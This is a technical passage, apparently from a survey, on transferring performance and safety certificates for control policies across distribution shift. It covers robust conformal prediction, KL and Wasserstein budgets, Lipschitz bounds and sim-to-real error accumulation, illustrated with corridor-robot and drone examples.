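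The table compares their robust bounds with a rough recomputation that applies the binary KL conversion with their ordinary bound on the source as $\varepsilon$. The last two columns give the true cost on the target, estimated from 100,000 environments, and the ordinary bound they obtained by training on the target.

| Environments | Ordinary bound, source | Recomputed robust bound | Reported robust bound | True target cost | Ordinary bound, trained on target |
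|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.224 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

The recomputed figures don't match the published ones exactly, probably because Majumdar and colleagues optimized a separate distribution over policies for the robust bound. The figures are close enough for a reader to check the result by hand.

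With 5,000 environments, the robust certificate guarantees a collision rate of at most 19.7%, while the true rate is 8.2%. More source data would close only a small part of this gap. The ordinary policy's true collision rate on the source distribution is about 5.4%, and even knowing this exactly would give a robust bound of 16.7%. The rest of the gap arises because the bound must cover every target within the stated distance, including ones much worse than uniform radii. Target data help far more here, since 500 target environments gave a bound of 17.0%, compared with 18.5% from 10,000 source environments.

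The density ratio in this example grows without bound as the radius approaches its maximum of 1.10 meters, because the Beta density falls to zero there and the uniform density does not. The rule $w\varepsilon$ therefore gives no certificate, and neither does CVaR at any level. The KL divergence is still small, because the ratio exceeds 10 only within about a tenth of a millimeter of the largest radius. An engineer who knew the ratio at every radius could apply the sharper rule for rare high ratios. With 5,000 environments, that rule gives 14.4%, but only for this target.

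### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction lowers the performance floor given by ordinary conformal prediction so that it holds with the same probability for every target distribution within a stated distance of the source. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for f-divergences, a family of distances that average some function of the density ratio over the source and include KL divergence.

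Their argument reverses the two-coin argument. To be right in 90% of target cases, the engineer finds the lowest source level that guarantees at least 90% on any target within the KL budget. For a budget of 0.0819, that level is 97.9%, since $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\,\|\,0.021)$ is about 0.08. The engineer then applies ordinary conformal prediction at this stricter level, which requires at least 48 tested tasks instead of 9. Like other basic conformal guarantees, this one has no separate $\delta$.

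If the actual shift exceeds the budget, the guarantee weakens gradually. In this example, a shift of twice the budget would reduce coverage to about 86%.

Cauchois and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the budget $\rho$. Their procedure searches the source data for sizable groups of cases in which the predictions do worst, then picks a $\rho$ large enough to cover those groups. They call this well motivated but heuristic. Source data alone can't reveal how far away the target is. Still, a budget of zero is hard to defend. They cite a study in which researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections by following the original procedures. Accuracy still fell from the published figures by 3–15% on one collection and by more than 11% on the other.

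*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes this method for using a single budget to cover both changes in the mix of inputs and changes in the outcome for a given input. Treating the two separately makes the prediction sets more efficient. For example, the new tasks might include more tiled corridors, which is the first kind of change, or the tiled corridors might have become more slippery, which is the second.

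*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction while a controller runs. Its monitor predicts the system's path, widens the prediction to allow for a bounded f-divergence, and checks the worst path in that range against a formal safety rule. If that path breaks the rule, a safety override takes control.

### Planning among moving obstacles

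Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use the method to steer a vehicle among others whose behavior may have changed since the data were collected. Their aim is to keep the budget small by first bringing the source closer to the target. They assume that the change depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. The planner then works as follows:

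1. The vehicle measures this quantity.
2. A generative model, trained on data from various conditions, produces hundreds of artificial prediction errors typical of the measured value.
3. The planner takes a high quantile $C$ of these errors and adds a margin $\Delta(r)$, where $r$ is a limit on the distance between the artificial errors and the real ones.
4. The vehicle chooses a path that stays clear of every position within this enlarged error of the predicted ones, and repeats the planning at the next time step.

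The ambiguity set in step 3 contains every distribution of errors within $r$ of the artificial one:

$$\mathcal U_r=\{Q:\;d(Q,\,R_{\text{model}})\le r\}$$

The distance $d$ can be total variation, a KL divergence or another measure. If $r$ is large enough and the planner finds a permitted path at every step, the vehicle avoids collisions with at least the chosen probability.

The test used a simulated two-lane road with two other moving agents and a required probability of 90%. Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments in which the other agents headed for increasingly different positions across the road. Five of the ten provided training data for the generative model. They compared four planners:

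| Data for the prediction errors | Margin for remaining shift | Result when the vehicle plans once at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of conditions | None | Frequent safety violations |
| Generated for the observed conditions | None | Some safety violations |
| Generated for the observed conditions | Estimated from target data | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage kept |
| Generated for the observed conditions | Calculated from the model's error | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage kept |

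When the vehicle replanned at every step, the first two planners had fewer collisions, even where their prediction regions had less than the required coverage. Replanning can therefore prevent collisions when the coverage guarantee fails, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid.

The experiments measured the shift with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the farthest that any error has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last planner's margin comes from a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a kind of average over all the moves. A small average doesn't limit the largest move, so the planner's good coverage in the experiments doesn't follow from the theorem.

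Speed is another difficulty. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors raised this to just under half a second. That is longer than the simulated vehicle's time step of 0.125 seconds, though Rahaman and colleagues consider anything under one second fast enough for real-time use. They leave to future work the case in which other agents react to the vehicle's plans.

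### The largest tolerable shift

All these certificates require a value for $\rho$. Engineers often lack the data to estimate it, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the shift is unknowable without prior knowledge. Without an estimate, an engineer can instead fix the highest acceptable failure rate on the target and solve for the largest shift that keeps the policy within it.

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest KL shift that pushes its performance past a chosen threshold. It argues that a performance threshold is easier to interpret than a budget on the shift, as does *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). Earlier, *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) measured how sensitive a statistical parameter is to KL shifts.

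For a failure-rate certificate the calculation is short. Suppose the source certificate is $\varepsilon=5\%$ and the user accepts 15% on the target. The largest tolerable total variation distance is $0.15-0.05=0.10$. The largest KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.15\,\|\,0.05)=0.15\ln 3+0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.95}\approx 0.070$$

and the largest density ratio is $0.15/0.05=3$. The engineer can do this after testing without weakening the confidence. If the source certificate is true, the target certificates for all budgets are true as well.

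Testing more source tasks increases the tolerable shift, but by very different amounts. The table keeps the 15% limit, uses 99% confidence, and assumes that every tested task passes.

| Source tasks | $\varepsilon$ | Total variation | KL divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.070 | 3 |
| 459 | 1% | 0.14 | 0.277 | 15 |
| 4,603 | 0.1% | 0.149 | 0.614 | 150 |

Under total variation, the tolerable shift cannot exceed 0.15, so increasing the number of tasks from 459 to 4,603 barely raises it. The same increase makes the tolerable ratio ten times larger under a density-ratio limit.

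A KL divergence of 0.070 means little to a building manager, so the engineer should translate it into a concrete change. Suppose 10% of the source corridors are tiled, and the target differs only in the proportion of tiled corridors. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the total variation limit allows up to 20% tiled corridors, the KL limit about 23%, and the density-ratio limit 30%. A target needs to satisfy only one of the three limits, so here the engineer can use the density-ratio limit. In the obstacle test, the density ratio was unbounded and the KL divergence was the better choice.

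The calculation does not show that the target is within the limit. It lets the manager measure how much the tasks have changed instead of how well the policy performs in the new building. The manager can do this by counting tiled corridors before the robot runs there.

### Tasks outside the source's support

A KL budget cannot cover a target that includes tasks the source cannot produce. The density ratio is infinite on those tasks, which makes the KL divergence infinite however rare they are. If 99% of target corridors match the source and 1% have a new kind of floor, the conversion gives no certificate. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that earlier robust conformal methods based on f-divergences share this limitation.

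The total variation distance to the same target is only 0.01. A bound on total variation distance can cover new tasks because it allows probability to move anywhere, including outside the source's support. New tasks raise the certificate by their full share $m$, since all of them might fail. With 10% new tasks, no other change and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the certificate is 15%. The earlier calculation for this case gave 14.5% because it used the fact that the other 90% had the same proportions as the source.

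The certificate weakens by the same amount even when the new tasks are barely harder for the policy. Suppose every source corridor has a slip probability of exactly 0.02 and every target corridor 0.0201. The policy's success probability falls by only about 0.0005. But the two distributions have no corridors in common, so their total variation distance is 1, and the certificate no longer rules out the policy failing in every target corridor.

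Aolaritei and colleagues deal with this by adding a second allowance. Every case may first move a short distance, and then a fraction $\rho$ may move anywhere. Herceg and Antunes replace the KL budget in PAC-Bayes control with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that cases have to move, and also allow unbounded costs.

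## When the target contains tasks never sampled

A small change in the task parameters is harmless only if performance cannot change much over that distance. As the two-worlds argument showed, source data alone cannot guarantee this. To cover unsampled tasks, the engineer also needs limits on how fast performance changes with the parameters and on how far the target tasks lie from the source tasks.

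### How fast performance can change

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that performance can change per unit of change in a task's parameters. For any two tasks $M$ and $M'$,

$$|J_M-J_{M'}|\le L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(M,M')$$

In the corridor, the only parameter is the slip probability $p$, and the distance between two corridors is the difference in $p$. The slope of $J=(1-p)^5$ is $-5(1-p)^4$. It is steepest at $p=0$, where it equals $-5$, so $L=5$. Raising $p$ by 0.01 therefore lowers the probability of success by at most 0.05.

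If tasks differ in several parameters, the engineer must put them on a common scale, since a degree of slope and a kilogram of load can't be compared directly. One solution is to weight each parameter by the maximum change in performance per unit change in that parameter. The distance between two tasks is then the sum of the weighted differences, and $L$ is 1.

### The Wasserstein distance

The distance between whole distributions builds on the distance between tasks. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, describe it as the minimum cost of transporting the probability of one distribution to where the other has it. A transport plan $Q$ pairs source tasks with target tasks so that the first members of the pairs follow $D$ and the second members follow $D'$. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the lowest average distance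 that any plan achieves:

$$W(D,D')=\inf_{Q}\;\mathbb E_{(M,M')\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{dist}(M,M')\big]$$

The optimal transport plan from the crude source to the target with equal shares moves 40% of all corridors from a slip probability of 0.02 to 0.10 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance is $0.4\times 0.08=0.032$. In the earlier example, where every slip probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0201, the total variation distance was 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0001.

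### Three rules for moving a certificate

Suppose first that some plan moves no task by more than $d$. If the policy reaches the threshold $B$ in a source task, it reaches at least $B-Ld$ in the target task paired with it. A certificate at $B$ therefore becomes a certificate at $B-Ld$, with the same $\varepsilon$ and the same confidence:

$$\Pr_{D'}[J\ge B-Ld]\;\ge\;\Pr_D[J\ge B]$$

A corridor with slip probability $p=0.04$ has $J\approx 0.815$. If wear raises $p to 0.06, the rule guarantees that $J$ is at least $0.815-5\times 0.02=0.715$. The true value is 0.734, higher than the bound because $J$ falls at a rate nearer 4 than 5 in this range.

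A limit on the largest move is a lot to ask, since a single unusual corridor can break it. If the engineer knows only that the Wasserstein distance is at most $r$, averaging the Lipschitz inequality over the pairs still gives a bound on average performance:

$$\mathbb E_{D'}[J]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_D[J]-Lr$$

For the target with equal shares, the lower bound is $0.873-5\times 0.032=0.713$, and the true average is 0.747. For the move from 0.02 to 0.0201, the average falls by at most 0.0005. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality shows that no tighter bound holds for every function with Lipschitz constant $L$, because the average of at least one such function changes by exactly $L$ times the distance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies the same theorem to errors in a simulator's predictions of the next state.

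The remaining case combines a certificate on the share of tasks with a limit on the average move. By Markov's inequality, at most a share $r/d$ of tasks can move farther than $d$, since otherwise those tasks alone would push the average above $r$. All other tasks lose at most $Ld$, so for any $d>0$,

$$\Pr_{D'}[J\ge B-Ld]\;\ge\;\Pr_D[J\ge B]-\frac rd$$

Suppose $r=0.002$, $d=0.02$, and 95% of source corridors reach $B=0.8$. Then at least $95\%-10\%=85\%$ of target corridors reach 0.7. If we use the exact formula for $J$ instead of $L$, the worst target within this budget has about 87% of its corridors at or above 0.7.

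The choice of $d$ trades the threshold against the share:

| $d$ | Share that may move farther | Threshold on the target | Guaranteed share of target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.04 | 5% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.30 | 93% |

All four rows follow from one source certificate at $B=0.8$, so the engineer can pick a row after testing without lowering the confidence. If the target threshold must be exactly 0.7, each $d$ needs its own source certificate, at threshold $0.7+5d$. If the engineer then tries $h$ values of $d$ and keeps the best, the confidence falls to $1-h\delta$.

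Sometimes the engineer can state what share of tasks may move any distance and how far the rest may move, which is the two-part budget of Aolaritei and colleagues. If 5% of target corridors may be anything and the others lie within 0.01 of the source, a 95% certificate at 0.8 becomes a 90% certificate at 0.75. Rahaman and colleagues make the matching correction for prediction errors. They raise the quantile level by the share that may move anywhere, then add the distance allowed for the rest to the resulting quantile.

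### Testing the neighborhood of each task

An engineer can avoid the constant $L$ by checking directly what happens near each tested task. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for predictors and decisions that an optimization program fits to data. A sampled case counts as safe only if every case within a radius $R$ of it is safe too. If the target lies within Wasserstein distance $\mu$ of the source, the probability of failure on the target is at most the probability of failing this stricter test on the source, plus $\mu/R$. The proof uses Markov's inequality as above, with $R$ in place of $d$.

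The method leaves the threshold unchanged when applied to a frozen policy. With $R=0.02$ and $B=0.8$, a corridor with $p=0.02$ passes the stricter test because the agent succeeds with probability 0.815 even at $p=0.04$. A corridor with $p=0.10$ fails it. If 25 of 250 corridors fail the stricter test, the source certificate is again $\varepsilon\approx 0.15$. With $\mu=0.002$, at most $15\%+10\%=25\%$ of target corridors have a success probability below 0.8. However, the stricter test counts corridors with $p$ between 0.024 and 0.044 as failures, although the policy succeeds in them with probability at least 0.8.

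This check is easy in the corridor because more slipping is always worse, so the engineer only needs to test the end of the range with the most slipping. Without such an ordering, a finite number of tests could miss tasks that fail, because the neighborhood contains infinitely many tasks. Campi and colleagues allow the optimization to use only a few perturbed copies of each case, but their bound still requires checking the whole neighborhood.

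They illustrate the bound with 500 points drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 1. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and a failure is a new point outside it. With $\mu=0.001$, they tried 30 values of $R$ and divided the permitted error among them to keep an overall confidence of 99.9%. The lowest bound on the failure probability was 0.209, at $R=0.023$, and $\mu/R$ accounts for 0.043 of it. They then looked for targets within the budget that had a high failure probability. Moving the outermost ring of probability to the edge of the disk gave a failure probability of 0.072, and moving points from just inside the hull to just outside it gave 0.118. The bound was therefore less than twice the failure probability of the second target. With 2,000 points and $\mu=0.0001$, the bound was 0.066 and the worst target they built had a failure probability of 0.037.

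Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, extend the result to dynamical systems. A reachable set contains the states that a system can be in at a given time. From $N$ recorded trajectories, their method fits one set for each time step and bounds the probability that a new trajectory leaves any of them. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the same bound applies to the probability of a collision. The bound covers a single run and does not give the share of tasks in which a policy performs well.

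The method works as follows:

1. It surrounds each recorded trajectory with all the trajectories within a radius $R$, or with a polygon-like approximation of that region.
2. It chooses the sets by weighing their total size against a penalty for leaving perturbed trajectories outside.
3. It counts the recorded trajectories that have a perturbed version outside the sets, or one used in the fit exactly on their boundary. This count is the adversarial complexity $s$.
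4. From $s$, $N$ and the chosen confidence, it computes a bound $\bar\epsilon(s)$ on the probability that some perturbed version of a new source trajectory leaves the sets.

For every distribution of trajectories within Wasserstein distance $\tilde\mu$ of the source, the probability of leaving the sets is then at most

$$\bar\epsilon(s)+\frac{\tilde\mu}{R}$$

The theorem assumes that the recorded trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, that the optimization problem is convex and has a single solution, and that trajectories land exactly on a boundary with probability zero. It requires no model of the dynamics or limit on the disturbances, but it does require a value for $\tilde\mu$, which must come from outside the source data.

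Pantazis and Chong tested the bound on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 time steps. They ran five experiments with 1,000 trajectories each, then drew 3,000 test trajectories whose starting points and disturbances were slightly shifted and more widely spread. They gave $\tilde\mu=0.0243$ as an upper limit on the shift. For balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (convex shapes built by adding line segments), the observed share of trajectories outside the sets stayed below the bound.

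Whether the bound is useful depends on $R$. In an earlier experiment with the same system, the perturbations were at most 0.03 in each coordinate. With $R=0.03$, the extra term alone would be 0.81. Reducing it to 0.10 would take $R=0.243$, which is comparable to the standard deviations of the system's starting points (about 0.3 and 0.2), and the sets would have to grow accordingly. Pantazis and Chong warn that the extra term can become large for very different distributions unless the user adjusts $R$. Their proposed next step is to build the Wasserstein budget into the fitting of the sets.

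### Jumps and long runs

Contact and collisions can make performance jump. A robot that needs a 54-centimeter gap always gets through a wider doorway and never through a narrower one. Its performance drops from 1 to 0 at a single width, so no finite $L$ exists. Random variation in its steering smooths the jump only a little. If the gap it needs varies normally between runs, with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, $J$ changes by up to 0.4 per centimeter. A target with doorways 2 centimeters narrower than the sampled ones would then lower a threshold of 0.8 to zero, even if all the doorways were a meter wide and the robot never came near the walls.

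*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. It replaces the worst-case constant with an average one. This helps a learner that will face the distribution over which the average was taken, but it does not protect a certificate against a new target, which may contain mostly doorways of about 54 centimeters. Testing neighborhoods works better when there is a jump, because a doorway of 60 centimeters passes with $R=2$ however steep the drop at 54 is.

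$L$ grows with the length of the run. In a corridor of $H$ steps with slip probability $p$ at each step, $J=(1-p)^H$ and $L=H$. With 100 steps, raising the slip probability by 0.001 lowers the guarantee by 0.1, and raising it by 0.01 removes the guarantee entirely.

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) gives a condition that keeps the constant finite however long the run. It concerns scores that discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Let $\kappa$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states, with the distance between the resulting distributions measured by $W$. Let $L_r$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward. After $k$ steps the states are at most $\kappa^k$ times as far apart as at the start, so the total difference in score per unit of initial distance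 is at most

$$L_r\sum_{k=0}^\infty(\gamma\kappa)^k=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa}\qquad\text{if }\gamma\kappa<1$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this is about $9L_r$ for $\kappa=0.9$ and $100L_r$ for $\kappa=1$. At $\kappa=1.02$ the condition fails and the sum has no limit. The engineer can apply the formula to task parameters by treating them as part of the state. But a slip probability stays constant throughout a run, so the difference between two tasks' slip probabilities never shrinks, and $\kappa$ is at least 1.

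The condition also concerns the best achievable score, and a particular policy's score can be less smooth. A policy that brakes at one speed and accelerates at a slightly lower one can make two nearly identical runs diverge. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) therefore assumes that both the policy and the transitions are Lipschitz.

### Why rollouts cannot certify the constant

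The engineer knows from the formula for $J$ that $L=5$ in the corridor. With a black-box simulator, the engineer would have only rollouts, and the obvious estimate of $L$ is the steepest slope between tested tasks. For corridors with $p=0.02$ and $p=0.10$, that slope is $(0.904-0.590)/0.08\approx 3.9$. Using 3.9 for $L$, the engineer would guarantee 0.865 at $p=0.03$, but the true value is 0.859. The error is small only because the curve is gentle. If $J$ fell to zero and recovered between the two tested corridors, the estimate would be the same.

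Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies this problem for noisy simulators whose average output depends on a set of inputs. The data cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ unless the engineer samples every possible input, because $L$ is a maximum over all inputs. They can give a lower bound at a chosen confidence, and Keslin proves that this bound approaches $L$ as the number of sampled inputs grows.

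A safety certificate needs an upper bound on $L$, since underestimating $L$ makes the guarantee stronger than is justified. Keslin suggests using the lower bound as an estimate and raising its permitted error $\alpha$ so that the estimate exceeds $L$ more often. But $\alpha$ is only the maximum fraction of the time that this can happen, and a certificate needs a guaranteed minimum.

With further assumptions about the function, sampling can work. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that an estimate from $n$ random samples falls short. Writing $q$ for the number of parameters, $t$ for a tolerance and $c$ for a constant that depends on $q$, the bound is

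$$3\exp\!\big(-n\,c\,t^{\,2q-1}\big)$$

At $t=0.1$, the factor $t^{2q-1}$ is $10^{-1}$ for one parameter and $10^{-9}$ for five. Even if $c$ stayed the same, the engineer would need a hundred million times as many samples for five parameters as for one. A usable $L$ is therefore more likely to come from a formula, a proof about the dynamics or a physical limit than from more rollouts.

### Changes that the parameters leave out

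The distance between tasks measures only the differences that their parameters describe. Suppose the corridors in the second building have the same slip probability as those in the first, 0.04, but are six steps long instead of five. The distance in $p$ is zero, so the first rule would leave the guarantee at 0.815. But the agent succeeds with probability $0.96^6\approx 0.783$, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

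Adding length as a parameter solves this problem, but the engineer has to think of it first. Lighting, worn wheels or an error in the simulator can also change performance without changing any listed parameter. Each added parameter requires a bound on how strongly it affects performance and makes the distance between distributions harder to estimate.

### Estimating the distance from data

The three rules take $r$ as given. An engineer who has descriptions of source and target tasks, such as slip measurements from both buildings, may want to estimate it. This is easy with one parameter, because the engineer can sort two samples of equal size, pair them in order and average the differences. With many parameters, the estimate becomes far too large.

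Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn laid the groundwork for using samples in this way. They draw a Wasserstein ball around the sample, which contains every distribution within some radius of it, and choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. A KL ball around the sample could not contain the true distribution if the parameters vary continuously, because every distribution in a KL ball gives positive probability to each sampled value, while a continuous distribution gives each value zero probability.

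The radius has to be at least as large as the average distance from a new task to the nearest sampled one, and this distance shrinks very slowly as samples are added when tasks have many parameters. Suppose each parameter is uniform between 0 and 1, and define the distance between two tasks as their largest difference in any one parameter. The tasks within distance $t$ of a sampled task fill at most a share $(2t)^q$ of the space, where $q$ is the number of parameters. Setting the combined share for all $n$ samples, $n(2t)^q$, to one half gives the distances in the table. At least half of all tasks lie farther than this distance from every sample.

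| Parameters | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.00000025 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.00035 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With ten parameters, two samples of 1,000 tasks from the same distribution would on average appear at least 0.12 apart, although the true distance is zero. If $L=1$, the engineer would subtract at least 0.12 from the certified average to allow for a shift that did not happen. Halving this apparent distance takes 1,024 times as many samples.

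The source certificate depends on a count of passes and failures, so it does not have this problem. Ninety tasks without a failure certify $\varepsilon=5\%$ whether a task has one parameter or a thousand. Only an estimated $r$ becomes loose. An engineer who can limit the shift another way, for example through a maintenance contract that keeps every slip probability within 0.01 of its original value, can use the first rule without estimating a distance.

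Independence between parameters also helps. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025), in *Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, replace the single ball with a set that has a separate transport budget for each independent component. For example, if floor slipperiness and corridor slope vary independently, the engineer can estimate their distributions separately and combine them. As data accumulate, these sets shrink much faster than a single ball with the same confidence of containing the true distribution. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of components, so Chaouach and colleagues reduce it by grouping similar sample points, which may require larger budgets.

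Another way to avoid the problem is to work with the scores alone. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that a shift within their two-part budget on the inputs becomes a shift of the same type in the one-dimensional score. However, even in one dimension a certified radius can depend on something unknown. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a radius for scores, using the largest move instead of the average one. For $n$ samples at confidence $1-\delta$, it is

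$$\frac1b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $b$ is the lowest probability density of the score anywhere in its range. With 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, the radius is 0.043 if $b=1$ and 0.43 if $b=0.1$. For scores that leave a gap in their range, as in the crude source, $b$ is zero and the formula gives no radius.

Because $b$ is usually unknown, practitioners tune the radius instead. In simulations with 1,000 samples from five known distributions, Long and colleagues found that tuned radii gave estimates 3–10% above the true 90% quantile, compared with 4–22% for a standard conformal correction. They could check this only because they knew the distributions. On real data, a tuned radius still protects against every distribution inside the ball, but the true distribution may lie outside it. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default when calibration and test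 data share a distribution.

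## When the dynamics change, as from simulator to machine

In the earlier example, moving from simulator to machine raised the slip probability from 0.02 to 0.05, and a corridor that had passed at $B=0.8$ failed. An engineer rarely knows the real slip probability, but may be able to bound the simulator's error on a single step and use that to work out a bound for the whole run.

### How errors per step add up

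Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulator's distribution of the next state and the machine's. Imagine running the policy in both at once from the same starting state. While the two runs are in the same state, the policy can take the same action in both. Two distributions at distance $\eta$ can produce their outcomes jointly in such a way that the outcomes agree with probability at least $1-\eta$. The two runs therefore stay identical for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$, and one can be safe and the other unsafe only if they separate:

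$$\big|\Pr_{\text{machine}}[\text{safe}]-\Pr_{\text{simulator}}[\text{safe}]\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\eta)^T\;\le\;T\eta$$

This is the earlier Simulation Lemma without its reward term. An error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, or 9.5 by the middle expression. We can't tighten this bound further if we know only $\eta$. For example, if the simulated floor never causes a slip and the real one causes one with probability 0.001 at each step, the success rate falls from 100% to 90.5%.

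If the limit $\eta$ on the simulator's error per step holds in every task, a simulator certificate at threshold $B$ becomes a machine certificate at $B-T\eta$ over $T$ steps, with the same $\varepsilon$ and the same confidence. With $\eta = 0.001$, guaranteeing 0.8 on the machine over 100 steps requires certifying 0.9 in the simulator. Over 1,000 steps, the same error per step can lower safety on the machine by 63 percentage points.

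The engineer can add up the average error at each step of the simulated run instead of using the worst error over all states, because an error in a state that the policy never enters cannot make the runs differ. Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.02 on icy patches and exact everywhere else. If the policy spends an average of five of its 100 steps on ice, the loss is again at most 10 points.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use the averaged form for discounted costs. Suppose each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the starting states have the same distribution in both systems, and $\bar\eta$ is the average error over the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation, with later steps discounted. The expected total cost then changes by at most

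$$\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\bar\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the number of steps at which the runs can separate, and the other the cost that can follow a separation. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\bar\eta=0.001$, the bound is 9.9, which is about a tenth of the largest possible total cost of 100, as in the run of 100 steps.

### A simulator that leaves out part of the drone

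A drone has to tilt to fly sideways. Its tilt affects its position and velocity, but they don't affect its tilt. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems with this one-way influence. They train the policy in a reduced model that contains only position and velocity and assumes the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a conventional controller tries to follow the commanded tilt, but the actual tilt lags behind. The difference between the two tilts is the tracking error.

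Their theorem states that the policy, without further training, keeps the full drone safe for $T$ steps with probability at least

$$1-\delta_c-\frac{L_c\,(e_0+\beta_c D_c)}{1-\alpha_c}$$

The subscript $c$, which the paper does not use, separates these symbols from the same letters used elsewhere.

| Symbol | Meaning in the theorem | Meaning of the letter elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_c$ | Expected number of unsafe steps per run that the training constraint allows | Chance that a certificate is false |
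| $L_c$ | Largest change in the next-state distribution, in total variation, per unit of tilt | Largest change in performance per unit of a task parameter |
| $\alpha_c$ | Share of the tracking error that remains after one step | Fraction of tasks in CVaR |
| $\beta_c$ | Tracking error added per unit of change in the command | Chance that the bound for one task is wrong |
| $D_c$ | Limit on the total expected change in the command over the run | Source distribution |
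| $e_0$ | Expected tracking error at the start | – |

The proof has four steps:

1. In the reduced model, the probability of at least one unsafe step is no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at most $\delta_c$.
2. On the full drone, the expected tracking error shrinks by the factor $\alpha_c$ at each step and grows by $\beta_c$ times the change in the command.
3. A tracking error of $e_t$ shifts the distribution of the next position and velocity by at most $L_c e_t$. These shifts add up over the run, just as $\eta$ did.
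4. An error that appears once persists in shrinking form, so it contributes $1+\alpha_c+\alpha_c^2+\dots=1/(1-\alpha_c)$ times its initial size. The initial errors are $e_0$ at the start and at most $\beta_c D_c$ from all later changes in the command.

Step 3 of the published proof bounds the largest shift over all possible commands by the average tracking error, which is not valid in general. The theorem still holds because the sum requires only the average shift along the run.

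For example, let $\delta_c=0.01$, $L_c=0.002$ per degree and $\beta_c=0.5$. The drone starts with an error of 1 degree, and the command changes by 18 degrees in total. If 80% of the tracking error remains after each step, the last term is $0.002\times(1+9)/0.2=0.10$, and the guarantee is 89%. With a faster controller that leaves 50%, the term falls to 0.04 and the guarantee rises to 95%.

The number of steps $T$ doesn't appear in the formula, but $D_c$ grows with $T$ if the policy keeps correcting its tilt. If the command changes by 1 degree at each of 100 steps, the slower controller's term is 0.51. Rabiei and colleagues suggest making up for the loss with a stricter limit in training. A stricter limit can only reduce $\delta_c$, so the guarantee can't exceed 49% as long as the term stays at 0.51.

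The theorem also assumes that the reduced model is exact whenever the tilt matches the command. It therefore covers lag in the tilt but not a wrong mass, a worn motor or unmodeled wind.

### What the quadrotor test leaves open

Rabiei and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated quadrotor (four-rotor drone) that moves in a vertical plane. Its goal is 9 meters away horizontally and 9 meters up, and flying past the goal horizontally is a safety violation. They varied the controller's natural frequency, which sets how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 rad/s. They also varied its damping ratio, which sets how strongly it suppresses oscillation, from 0.2 to 1.0. For each pair of settings, they flew the drone from 100 starting conditions.

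Violations occurred only at settings with a natural frequency of at most 5 rad/s and a damping ratio of at most 0.6, where the tracking error was also largest. This agrees with the theorem's prediction that better tracking preserves safety. However, 100 starts without a violation at a given setting only show, at 99% confidence, that its failure rate is below 4.5%, a looser bound than the 2.5% tolerance used in training.

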